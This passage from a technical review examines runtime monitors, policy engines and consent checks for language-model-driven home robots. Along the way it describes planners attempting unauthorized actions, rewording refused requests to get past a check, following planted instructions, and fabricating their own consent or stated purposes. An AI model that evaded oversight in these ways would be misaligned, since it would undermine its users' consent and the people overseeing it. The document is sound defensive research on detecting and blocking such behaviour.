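The proof relies on the planner having only one route to the motors, through admission and then the policy check. A request that fails admission never reaches the policy check, and one that the policy check denies or escalates goes no further. The researchers also examined 240,000 simulated decisions and found no bypass.

The result depends entirely on the motors accepting commands from a single channel. The framework's own takeover mode could break this assumption, and a remote operator's direct link to the arms would, unless those commands also pass through the enforcement point. The result also does not show that the decisions are good, since even a policy engine that allowed everything would satisfy it.

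Access control in ROS 2, a widely used set of software for building robots, can help create the single channel. A ROS 2 robot consists of programs called nodes, which exchange messages through named topics, services and actions. White and Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 Access Control Policies*, set out a format for stating which nodes may use which of these. It denies anything that a policy does not allow, and a denial overrides a permission, as in Cedar. The core of a policy for the woman's robot could be:

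```xml
<profile ns="/" node="planner">
  <topics publish="ALLOW">
    <topic>skill_requests</topic>
  </topics>
</profile>
<profile ns="/" node="enforcement_point">
  <topics publish="ALLOW">
    <topic>arm_commands</topic>
  </topics>
</profile>
```

The planner can then send requests but cannot command the arm. However, ROS 2 groups nodes into "enclaves", and every node in an enclave gets the combined permissions of all the nodes in it. If an engineer puts the planner and the enforcement point in the same enclave, the planner gains access to the arm. The two need separate enclaves, and therefore separate processes.

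ROS 2's security depends on how developers generate and configure its policies, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety. The tools described in *SROS2* (2022) can derive a policy from a running system, which saves work but would also permit any existing shortcut to the motors. *ROSClaw* (2026), a system that connects AI agents to ROS 2 robots, lists other ways around a simple speed limit, including alternative command topics and changes to the robot's settings. It therefore permits only listed interfaces, records blocked attempts, and has an emergency stop that works independently of the agent. None of these measures help if someone can send commands directly to the motors through a maintenance cable.

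ROS 2's permissions cannot express consent. The format has fields for nodes and channels, but not for a message's contents, the affected person or the purpose. A node allowed to command the arm is therefore allowed to make it lift a cup, a letter or the woman's hand.

The permissions are also slow to change. In the ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls*, a developer edits a file, signs it with a private key and then launches the node. The sample file is valid for ten years. This works for a rule about which program may drive the arm, but not for consent that a person may withdraw during dinner.

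### What the simulation measured

Qin and colleagues compared the framework with five alternatives in 1,000 simulated trials of a robot arm on a mobile base. In half the trials, the planner attempted something unauthorized, such as entering a forbidden zone or handling a restricted object. In the rest, a permitted action went wrong, for example because the arm used too much force or a person came too close.

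| Method | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Later violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
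| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Three methods share the 96.2% figure because the researchers gave them the same admission and policy rules. The researchers also built their own versions of AutoRT and RoboGuard, so the table does not rank the original systems.

The other 3.8% were unauthorized actions that passed the checks. The figure in the pooled results is slightly lower, at 3.4% (17 of 507 attempts). These actions were unauthorized because of their context, as when the planner called a registered skill in a setting where the rules did not permit it. Such errors matter for consent because much of what people agree to depends on context. The woman may welcome the robot in her bedroom to fetch a cardigan in the afternoon but not while she is dressing.

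The 61.3%, as noted earlier, largely reflects the sensitivity that the researchers chose. This was the watcher's probability of noticing a violation, averaged over four settings:

(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.60

The paper itself derives this relationship and attributes the small surplus to the watcher having more than one chance to detect a violation. When the researchers set the probability to 1, detection rose to 96.4% and unsafe continuation fell to zero. They warn that a more sensitive watcher would raise more false alarms, but give no figures. With the probability at zero, unsafe continuation was 79.6%, so detection does not account for all of the drop from 100% to 22.2%.

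The watcher detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it checked proximity only in the setting meant for spaces shared with people. A home robot should always use that setting. Even then, detection would depend on real sensors, which the study did not test.

The rules in these trials covered general policy, such as zones, forces and permissions, and no simulated person agreed to or refused anything. In a separate test of human approval, the framework blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. However, the researchers generated the approvals at random, so the test did not show whether the framework can recognize a genuine one.

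Admission and the policy check together took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases. The researchers expect ROS 2 message passing to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call.

### Contracts that halt a task

After a refusal, a planner may look for another way to do the same thing. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that prevents this. The paper's system, SafeGate, has a language model list the hazards in a command, then uses fixed rules to authorize the command, reject it or ask for more information. Authorized commands get a contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop everything when met.

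In the dinner plate example, an invariant could be that the letters stay on the table. A guard could require that the woman is not holding her fork when the robot reaches for the plate, and an abort condition could be that she says "stop". Software checks the plan against the contract before the robot starts, and the monitor checks again while the robot works. After any violation, the monitor halts the task and rejects every later action, so the planner cannot resume by rewording its request.

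A permanent halt suits a refusal better than a "not yet", which calls for a pause. The designer must also decide who can clear the halt, and after a refusal that should be the person who refused. The robot can't always freeze safely, for instance if the woman is leaning on its arm. The monitor checks conditions before and after each action but not during it, so a long action such as washing an arm would need to be split into shorter steps or monitored continuously.

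Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 written commands. It authorized 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones, whereas RoboGuard authorized 39% of the unsafe ones. In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous scenarios and RoboGuard let 28 through.

RoboGuard did far worse on this benchmark than in its own tests, probably because its developers had used openly harmful requests. Many of the benchmark's hazards came from missing information, as in a request to bring someone a bottle with unknown contents. SafeGate's developers also built the benchmark, which may have favored their system.

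These figures do not show how well the contracts work, because the written commands never reached that stage and SafeGate blocked everything in the simulated scenarios before the robot moved. The researchers tried the contracts on a real robot, but they report only that the monitoring was useful and give no numbers.

SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, and a robot that settles most ambiguities by itself will sometimes assume permission that nobody gave. GPT-4o, an older language model, asked about 91.3% of them when working alone, but it also questioned nearly half of the safe commands, which would soon exhaust a resident.

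### Controllers that do not name their actions

The largest technical gap is in learned controllers. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes vision-language-action models, which extend models trained on images and text so that they produce low-level robot actions. Asked to tidy the table, such a controller might move the hand two centimeters to the left, lower it, close the gripper, swing the arm and open the gripper again. If the hand is holding a letter above the bin, the last command discards it. A rule against discarding letters matches none of these commands, because none is labeled "discard".

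The same is true of touch. Handing the woman a cup and taking hold of her fingers may differ by a few centimeters of movement and some pressure.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not fit such controllers without restructuring, and suggest limiting how fast and where the hand can move. Other researchers have built filters at this level, mainly to prevent collisions. *VLSA* (2025) makes the smallest change to each command that will keep the robot within a safe set of positions. *VLA-Stem* (2026) includes a version of this filter for comparison. That version corrects the arm's motion but leaves the gripper command unchanged, so it could steer the letter around a lamp and still let the hand drop it in the bin.

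*Pre-VLA* (2026) evaluates each short batch of motor commands before the robot carries it out. Researchers might train a similar checker to recognize touching or discarding, but it would need many labeled examples and would still make mistakes.

Another approach is to have the controller write its plan in words, which a policy engine could then check against its rules. But establishing that the robot's movements will match the plan is difficult. In *Do What You Say* (2025), the controller writes such a plan, and a second model helps choose, from several candidate movements, one that should produce the planned outcome. This doesn't guarantee a match, because the comparison requires contextual judgment and the second model can get it wrong.

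For now, the most practical arrangement is probably the hybrid that Qin and colleagues mention, in which a planner calls named skills and each skill runs a learned controller. The rules then have a skill name to match again, but a controller running "wipe the table" may still sweep a letter onto the floor. Engineers can reduce the remaining risk by turning the most important rules into physical limits. For example, the enforcement point could keep the gripper closed above the bin unless the policy engine has allowed the robot to discard the object it is holding. It could also keep the hand out of a zone around the woman's body unless she has agreed to a touch or a handover.

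The limit at the bin should work fairly well because a bin seldom moves and has one main use. The zone around her body is much cruder. Once she has agreed to a handover, the robot's hand can enter the zone, whether to give her a cup or to stroke her wrist. A force limit would help, but it wouldn't prevent unwanted touches that are gentle.

### Checks based on false facts

All these checks depend on the robot knowing what is around it. Ravichandran and colleagues say RoboGuard requires an accurate map of the robot's surroundings. In one demonstration, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard added a constraint about them only after the robot found somebody. A consent check has the same weakness. If the robot mistakes a grandchild asleep under a blanket for a cushion, it will not look up the child's consent record.

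Encryption does not solve this problem. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that secure ROS 2 protects messages in transit but does not establish that their contents match the robot's physical state. Images can also be out of date. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the camera's view is consistent with the robot's recent movements, and fails in a controlled way when old images make recovery unreliable. A consent check could similarly reject any observation older than a set limit, since a woman who was leaning back five seconds ago may now have her hand on the plate.

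The gate in *AuthGuard-R* also requires sensitive entries to come from an acceptable source. A consent entry such as "she said yes" should come from the software that listens to her, never from the planner, which could otherwise supply the permission it needs. Even then, the entry could be wrong, because the listening software may mistake a voice on the radio for hers.

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) used an external observer to filter what language models did in small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalation in schools. They do not claim a formal guarantee, partly because software can only estimate the state of an interaction and social norms are hard to turn into tests. Both difficulties apply to a robot that has to judge whether someone is pulling away or just shifting in her chair.

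A robot can at least keep track of unknowns. SafeGate stores the relevant ones as separate entries, and a critical one triggers a question. Consent software should likewise distinguish "nobody is there" from "the camera image doesn't show whether anyone is there". If the lump under the blanket could be a child, the robot should leave the blanket alone and ask the grandmother.

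## Checking whether a chain of actions stays within what was agreed

A robot can identify every object correctly, follow its rules at every step, and still do something the woman never agreed to. Suppose she has allowed it to photograph the kitchen shelves to see what is running low, and to order groceries from the local shop. It photographs the shelf where she keeps her tea, and the planner attaches the photo to the shop's order form to show which brand she drinks. The photo also shows the medicine next to the tea, with her name on the label, so the shop now has her health data. The policy engine checked "photograph the shelf" and "send an order to the shop" separately and found a valid permission for each.

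Moving furniture can cause the same kind of problem. The woman lets the robot move chairs when it mops. It pushes one toward the window, another beside the sofa and a third into the hallway. It could easily put any of them back, but together the chairs leave a gap too narrow for her walking frame, so she can't get from her armchair to the bathroom.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their example, a user allows a software agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but nothing in the request shows where the file's contents came from.

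A better check on single actions would not help, because whether an action is allowed can depend on what came before it. Zhu and Wang (2026) show this in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* with an agent that is repairing a failed software update. The agent may select a version that nobody has reviewed, and it may direct customers to the selected version, but customers must never reach unreviewed code. Directing customers to that version is therefore allowed only after a review. A check that ignores earlier actions gives the same answer whether or not the review took place, so it is wrong in one of the two cases.

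Chains can go wrong in at least five ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Failure | Example in the woman's home | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Three moved chairs close off her route to the bathroom | Counters, budgets and measurements |
| Order | The robot clears the fridge shelf first and reads her the list afterwards | Monitors for rules about sequence |
| Information flow | The photo of the tea shelf takes her medicine labels to the shop | Labels that follow data |
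| Changed circumstances | She approves a clear-out in the morning, and the carer puts her lunch on that shelf at noon | Predicting the effect and checking it again |
| Purpose | The manufacturer uses shopping photos to work out how often she eats | Comparing the action with plans that would serve the purpose |

### Counting what builds up

The simplest way to stop actions from adding up to more than was agreed is to keep a running total. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor for software agents that keeps such totals, including how often the agent has called each tool. Before each call, it calculates the resulting totals and blocks the call if any would exceed its limit. A household could use the same method to cap the week's grocery spending or the minutes of video the robot records.

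A count is a poor measure for the chairs. Three chairs against a wall bother nobody, but a single chair in the bathroom doorway blocks it. The robot should instead calculate, before each move, how wide the narrowest point of her route would be afterwards, and make the move only if

width after the move ≥ minimum width

If her walking frame is 65 centimeters wide, the minimum might be 80. This check also accounts for chairs that the grandchild moved, which a count of the robot's own actions would miss. However, it protects only the routes that someone has listed, so the robot may block the path to the window where she waters her plants if nobody thought to include it.

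The designer also has to decide when a total resets. ContrAgent's counters reset with each session, so a robot with a limit of two chairs could move one on each of three days without reaching the limit. For furniture, the total should fall only when a chair is back in its place.

### Rules about order

A rule about order requires a record of earlier steps. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor called Agent-C that keeps one and checks it before every call. Its rule language has terms such as "Before", "After" and "Seq", the last of which requires two calls to happen in a given order. A rule for clearing out the fridge could be:

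```
Before(discard(item = x), True,
       f:ask_resident(item = y), x == y && output(f) == "yes")
```

Whenever the robot proposes to discard an item, it must already have asked the woman about that item and received a yes. "True" means that the rule applies to every item. Agent-C handles each proposed call in four steps:

1. It looks up any facts about the current state that the rules mention.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, and translates the record and the rules into formal logic.
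3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, looks for some way of continuing the record that would satisfy every rule.
4. If there is one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the language model has to propose something else, and after a set number of attempts Agent-C records an error.

The fridge rule requires only that the woman said yes at some earlier time. If she says yes at ten o'clock and changes her mind five minutes later, the rule still permits the robot to throw the item out. The designer can fix this by adding a condition that her consent record is valid when the robot acts, since Agent-C's rules can refer to the current state as well as to past calls.

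An "after" rule sets no deadline for the action it requires. Under the rule "after opening the medicine cupboard, close it", the robot could open the cupboard and do fifty other things without breaking the rule, because it might still close the door later. If the robot stops while the cupboard is open, Agent-C can mark the run as unfinished, but it can't close the door.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, using 165 ordinary tasks and 34 hostile ones in which a simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids. Agents with Agent-C obeyed the rules in every task. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, broke the shop's rules in 7% of the ordinary tasks and 76% of the hostile ones. With Agent-C, this model also completed more of the ordinary shop tasks correctly (80.5% instead of 76.5%), probably because Agent-C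 prompted it to find an acceptable alternative. But Agent-C slowed the agents down. With a smaller open model, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

Agent-C's perfect score follows from its design, which blocks every call that breaks a rule, so the score doesn't prove that the rules capture the policy. The researchers also compiled a separate list of harmful actions for the hostile tasks, and the agents with Agent-C carried out none of them, which is some evidence that the rules did capture it.

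Two features of this setup would cause problems in a home. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the state it checks, but in a kitchen the carer changes it whenever she puts something in the fridge. The researchers also recorded customers' approvals through a tool added to the agent's toolset, so the planner itself reports each approval. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a safer arrangement for software agents, in which each confirmation comes from a trusted source, covers one exact proposal in one version of the surrounding state, and can be used only once.

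ContrAgent also enforces rules about order, but it avoids the solver by updating a compact summary of what each rule still requires. On customer-service tasks in seven fields, it raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent blocked from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted tasks barely changed (91% to 90%). Putting the same procedures in the model's prompt blocked 94% of forbidden requests but cut completion to 64%. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. A robot maker that replaces its planner with each software update therefore has good reason to keep such rules outside the planner.

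In a separate test on recordings of agents, ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe ones. The cases it missed depended on what the events meant rather than on the procedure, and a home robot will meet many cases like that. For example, a monitor can confirm that the robot asked about the ham before throwing it out, but not whether the woman misheard "ham" as "jam" when she answered.

### Labels that follow data

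To stop the photo from reaching the shop, the software has to track the information in it. Hossain and colleagues do this with lineage, a record of which inputs each file came from. If software makes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file keeps the labels L of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

If the shelf photo has the label "may show medicines", an order that includes the photo gets the label too, and renaming the file does not remove it. Before the robot sends anything, the monitor compares the labels with the woman's limits. It returns "allowed", "violation", or "unknown" if the record of where the file came from is incomplete.

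The researchers tested the monitor on two small language models that worked with email, documents and purchasing. In runs with planted instructions meant to mislead the agent, one model carried out a forbidden action 43.3% of the time without the monitor and 5.0% with it. With the monitor, it finished 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. In a separate set of 120 violations, the monitor detected 89.2%, including 38 of the 40 visible in a single call and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. Without the lineage links, it detected only 48 of those 80. When the researchers withheld part of the event record, the monitor returned "unknown" more often and blocked those cases, so the agent finished only 76.7% of the harmless tasks. A home robot's record is incomplete most of the time, because the robot sees only part of what happens.

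Labels also have to be correct when they are first assigned. If the camera software doesn't notice a pill box behind the tea, the photo gets no medicine label. It is safer to label every indoor picture as private and to require a specific reason for removing the label.

The labels then tend to spread too far. A shopping list that the robot makes from the photo inherits the photo's label, even if it contains only tea and milk, so the woman could never order groceries this way. A trusted program must be allowed to remove the label, such as one that can output only product names from the shop's catalogue. But even a list of products can be revealing. An order for drinks thickener, for example, suggests that somebody in the house has trouble swallowing.

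Physical objects need something similar. If the robot puts a letter into a bag of old newspapers, the bag should get the same protection as the letter. Otherwise, the robot may take both out with the recycling.

When the monitor returns "unknown", the robot can ask the woman, but her decision depends heavily on what it tells her. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or reject requests from a software agent, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 32.5% with a full chronological log, and to 24.2% with a screen that presented the same facts as a single consequence and linked to the steps behind it. The study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between the log and the consequence screen. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the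 two did equally badly, with 7 of 30 requests approved under each.

The robot should therefore tell her what the picture shows instead of only asking, "Shall I send the order?" It could say, "The picture shows your tablets and your name. Shall I send it, or only the list?" If she has already said that nobody outside the house may learn about her medicines, it should leave the picture out without asking. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

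### Consent that goes stale

An approval becomes stale consent when the situation changes and it no longer matches what will happen. Suppose that at ten o'clock the robot proposes to throw away everything on the bottom shelf of the fridge that is past its date. It reads out "the yogurt and the ham", and the woman says yes. At noon the carer puts her lunch on that shelf, in an old margarine tub with last month's date on the lid. If the robot runs the approved command at one o'clock, it will throw the lunch away.

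*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* analyzes this problem in software agents. A user normally approves a tool, a session or a particular call with its arguments. Approving a whole tool ignores the arguments, which is the weakness ConLeash addresses. But even identical arguments can have different effects at different times. A mailing list may gain a member after the user approves an email to it, or "the latest version" may come to refer to a different file. A database search may find new entries, and the system may fill in a default value the user never saw.

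The paper's remedy, EffectGuard, wraps around any agent and has three steps:

1. It performs a dry run, working out exactly what the call would change without changing anything.
2. It asks the user to approve that effect, such as "discard this yogurt and this ham".
3. Immediately before the call runs, it works out the effect again and goes ahead only if the approved effect covers the new one:

effect now ⊆ effect approved

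If the woman has eaten the yogurt in the meantime, the new effect is smaller than the one she approved, and the robot can discard the ham without asking her again. If the tub has appeared on the shelf, the new effect is larger, so the robot needs re-consent and should ask about the tub.

The researchers had language models generate tool calls in four controlled software environments, with four tool designs in each. When approval covered the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the 1,377 valid proposals, or about 107, led to an unsafe effect broader than the user had approved. EffectGuard prevented all of them. Locking approval to a snapshot, so that any change cancels it, also prevented every unsafe effect but blocked harmless cases such as the eaten yogurt. EffectGuard blocked none of those. Another method replaced vague arguments with specific ones before asking the user. It worked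 well where it was possible, but it was possible in only 49.0% of cases and still let some unsafe effects through.

The zero is impressive, but it depends on an accurate dry run, which is much easier to get in a controlled software environment than in a kitchen. *AID-Guard* (2026), another guard that authorizes an agent's effects, had weaker results. When planted instructions led two language models to propose dangerous calls, it rejected 30 of 36 from one model and 11 of 17 from the other.

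Stale consent was much more common when tools accepted changeable references than when they required specific items. A robot maker can use this finding without building a dry run. A discard skill should take a list of particular objects that the robot has seen and the woman has heard about, and should reject descriptions such as "everything past its date".

### Why a home is harder to rehearse than a database

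A robot has to predict what a movement will do because it can't try the movement on a copy of the kitchen first, the way a database can run a command on a temporary copy and list the entries that would change. The robot's prediction depends on things it may not have measured, such as whether the lid of the tub is loose.

A database can also stop other programs from changing an entry between the final check and the update, but nobody can keep the carer out of the fridge while the robot works. The robot's action also takes longer than a database update, so a check made immediately before it starts may be a minute old by the time the food reaches the bin. The robot should repeat the check at the last moment when it can still turn back, with the item in its hand and the bin still closed.

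The hardest problem is that a physical action has no complete list of effects. Deleting a database entry changes that entry and whatever depends on it, and the software can list both. Moving a chair changes where the chair is, but it may also scratch the floor, wake someone, or take away the support the woman reaches for when she gets up at night. The robot can compare new effects with approved ones only if somebody included those effects in the model. Zhu and Wang's monitor prevented every forbidden outcome in 48 test cases and completed all 48 harmless counterparts, but they explicitly exclude physical consequences that nobody has modeled.

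Some effects are still predictable enough to check. With a decent map, a robot can calculate whether a chair would block a route. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) mentions a software system called Cordon, which collects an agent's changes in a separate copy of the data and checks them together before making them final. The robot could similarly put everything it plans to throw out on a tray for the woman to look over, where she would see the margarine tub and the carer might too.

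Sorting skills by their effect would help the robot decide which ones need this treatment. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) divides software tools into those that only calculate, those that read, those that make correctable changes, and those that permanently destroy something. It calls a sequence effect-safe if the user has confirmed every destructive step beforehand, the agent reads the current state before changing it, and the agent never repeats an action that would take effect twice, such as placing an order. These are sensible rules for a home robot, but the categories would mislead a designer about cameras. Photographing a shelf counts as reading because it changes nothing in the room, but the photo exposed the woman's medicines.

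### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however well engineers build it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. The term covers privacy as well as injury. A rule is a safety property if every sequence that breaks it does so at some definite step, after which nothing can repair the violation:

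sequence σ breaks the rule ⇒ for some step i, every continuation of σ₁ … σᵢ breaks the rule

"Never throw out a letter" is a safety property, but "put the chairs back eventually" is not, because the robot might still put them back however long they have stood in the hallway.

Adding a deadline turns the second rule into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. If the chairs must be back by six, halting the robot at one minute to six won't put them back.

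The woman's movements are also something a monitor can observe but not control. It can't enforce "the robot is never in the hallway while she is walking there", because she may walk in when the robot is already inside. The monitor can enforce "the robot enters the hallway only if she would still have room to pass", because it can stop the robot from entering. Designers should write rules about people as limits on the robot's actions wherever they can.

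Information flow causes a deeper problem. Schneider gives the example of a program that must not send anything after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", by refusing every message in the second. A similar rule could bar the robot from contacting the shop after photographing a shelf. This would keep the woman's medicines private, but it would also stop the robot from ordering her tea.

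A monitor cannot enforce exactly a user's rule that the shop learn nothing about her medicines, because it observes only what actually happens. Suppose the robot leaves grapefruit off the order whenever her shelf holds a medicine that reacts badly with it. The order looks ordinary, and whether it reveals anything depends on what the robot would have ordered if the shelf had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, as labels do, but that rule also blocks some harmless orders.

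A monitor that can change a sequence of actions can enforce more rules than one that can only halt it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analyzed edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a group of actions and release them only when the whole group is acceptable, much as a bank completes both halves of a transfer or neither. It can therefore enforce rules that a sequence may break temporarily, as long as the sequence keeps returning to a state that obeys them. In the grocery example, the monitor could hold the order until the robot has removed the picture and read the list aloud.

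In theory, an edit automaton may have unlimited memory, which real machines lack. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which applies edit automata to industrial control systems, cites a proof that those with finite memory can enforce only some of the rules that a finite automaton can describe.

A robot would also run into a limitation that Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge. A monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then cancel the email, because no reply will come until the email is actually sent. Nor can it simulate moving a chair when the robot needs the space to mop. Inserting a physical action can also cause problems. For example, if the monitor makes the robot put the chair back after the woman has left her handbag on it, the robot moves her belongings without asking.

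### Why actions do not reveal their purpose

The woman might agree to photographs only for shopping. The policy engine can record that purpose, but checking that it is followed is harder. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, explain why with the example of a hospital physician who also owns a private practice. The physician sends a patient's record to the practice, which has a new method for finding bone damage in X-rays. The action is the same whether the purpose is to reach a diagnosis, which the law allows, or to earn a fee.

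They answer that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor can build a model of the situation that scores how well each action serves treatment, and then work out the best plans. If none of them includes sending the record, the auditor can conclude that the physician did not send it for treatment. For example, sending the record before taking the X-ray could not have helped, since the practice works only from X-rays. The method can't confirm a purpose, because even when one of the best plans includes sending the record, the physician may have sent it for profit.

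It also excludes redundant actions, those that could be removed from the plan without affecting the result. If the shop could fill the order just as well from a list, attaching the photo would be redundant and so not for shopping. But if the photo helps the shop find the right tea, attaching it does serve that purpose, even though it still reveals the tablets.

Unlike the auditor, an engineer can read the robot's plan. That may help with debugging, but the stated reason for an action is weak evidence because a planner can attach "for shopping" to anything. Zhu and Wang treat a planner's explanations as untrusted when granting authority. According to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), privacy policies usually treat purposes as names with no defined meaning, so checking against many of them would not reveal a false reason anyway. A more reliable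 approach is to turn the purpose into limits that software can check, such as deleting each shelf photo once the list is ready. If the manufacturer gets a copy, no monitor on the robot can control how the manufacturer uses the photos later.

### How small error rates add up

In the cases of the photo and the chairs, every single decision was correct, so even a perfect check on individual steps would not have prevented the harm. Long chains also give ordinary mistakes more chances to occur. Suppose the policy engine wrongly permits an action at 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one wrongful permit in 50 steps is

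1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or about 39.5%. To keep the risk for the whole chain below 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an engine is that reliable would take roughly 15,000 independent test steps without an error.

The 1% here is a share of all steps. Test results often give a different figure, the share of forbidden requests that the engine lets through. If that figure is 1% and five of the 50 steps are forbidden, the chance that the engine lets at least one of them through is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

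Errors in a home often share a cause, so they are not independent. If the camera software mistakes one glossy hospital letter for a leaflet, it will probably make the same mistake with the next. In the extreme case, where the engine is wrong either at all 50 steps or at none, the chance that a chain contains an error is only 1%, but a chain that does is wrong at every step. If no chain ever contained more than one error, the chance would be 50%. The average in both cases is half an error per chain, as it is when errors are independent. Assuming independence when errors share a cause therefore overstates how many chains contain errors and understates how many errors those chains contain.

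Independence also fails when the planner keeps rewording a refused request until some version is approved, because each refusal helps the planner choose the next wording. A permanent halt like SafeGate's prevents these retries.

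## Keeping consent intact when a task is handed to another robot or person

When one robot, software agent or person delegates a task to another, the limits set on the task may not be passed on with it. Suppose the woman agrees that the delivery robot may fetch her refill, but she wants the parcel put into her own hands because her daughter doesn't know about one of the drugs. The home robot sends the delivery robot the message "collect parcel from pharmacy, bring to house", which leaves out her condition. Both robots follow their instructions, but the daughter is visiting, and she opens the door and takes the parcel.

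### How consent degrades along a chain

Haklidir calls this consent chain degradation. As consent passes from one robot to the next, it becomes less specific, less valid and less suited to the situation. The paper writes each handover as

Cᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ₋₁, δᵢ, εᵢ)

Here Cᵢ₋₁ is the consent the sender works from, and Cᵢ is the version that reaches the receiver. The drift δ is the difference between what the sender meant and what the receiver understood, and ε is the change in the surroundings since the person agreed. The function f depends on how the sender passes tasks on. In the parcel example, δ is the missing condition and ε is the daughter's visit. The equation only organizes the problem, and no software can compute it as it stands.

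Haklidir lists four properties of the problem. Physical irreversibility means a robot often cannot undo a mistake, such as giving someone the wrong pill. Temporal decay means people change their minds, and a chain of robots lengthens the time between consent and action. Contextual opacity means robots further along the chain lack information about the conditions and preferences that came with the original consent. Scope ambiguity means several reasonable interpretations can add up to something the person never authorized.

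The paper presents these properties as distinguishing robots from software agents, but only the first clearly does. Approvals go stale in software too, and nobody can take back a leaked medical file.

The same problem arises when people pass data to other people. SMARTmania recounts how development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes in 2020 to train its AI. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but some of the gig workers in Venezuela who labeled objects in the pictures shared some of the pictures in closed groups on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer and the labeling company both called the sharing a breach of contract, but strangers had already seen the pictures.

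### Haklidir's design

Haklidir's proposed remedy is CoRVE, the Consent Runtime Verification Framework for Embodied Agents. Its first layer compares an action with the consent tuple. The second, the delegation tracker, records who passed the task to whom at each handover, which part of the consent went with it, when and in what circumstances, and how far the meaning drifted. The third rates how irreversible a physical action is, from 0 to 1. Actions rated below 0.3 are Tier 1 (reversible), those from 0.3 up to 0.7 are Tier 2 (partially reversible), and the rest are Tier 3 (irreversible). Every Tier 3 action requires fresh consent.

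The tracker also calculates a scope-creep score:

ScopeCreep(n) = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| / |Cₙ|

S₀ is the set of permissions the person originally gave, and Cₙ is the set in force after n handovers. Each permission is a combination of action, place and time. The score is the share of permissions in Cₙ that are not in S₀.

A separate severity score determines whether the robot should seek re-consent:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

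IR is the irreversibility rating. Δt is the time since the person agreed, divided by the longest time consent may last. D is the number of handovers divided by the maximum allowed, and A is the ambiguity of the original consent. All four lie between 0 and 1, and the weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1. If Γ exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the person again or has a human check the action.

In the paper's worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a nurse robot. The nurse robot hands medicine delivery to a pharmacy robot, which has a bedside robot give the medicine three hours after the patient agreed. Consent may last eight hours, and a chain may have five handovers. Haklidir scores moving a pillow for comparison.

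| Term | Weight | Medication: value | Medication: contribution | Pillow: value | Pillow: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Time | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Handovers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
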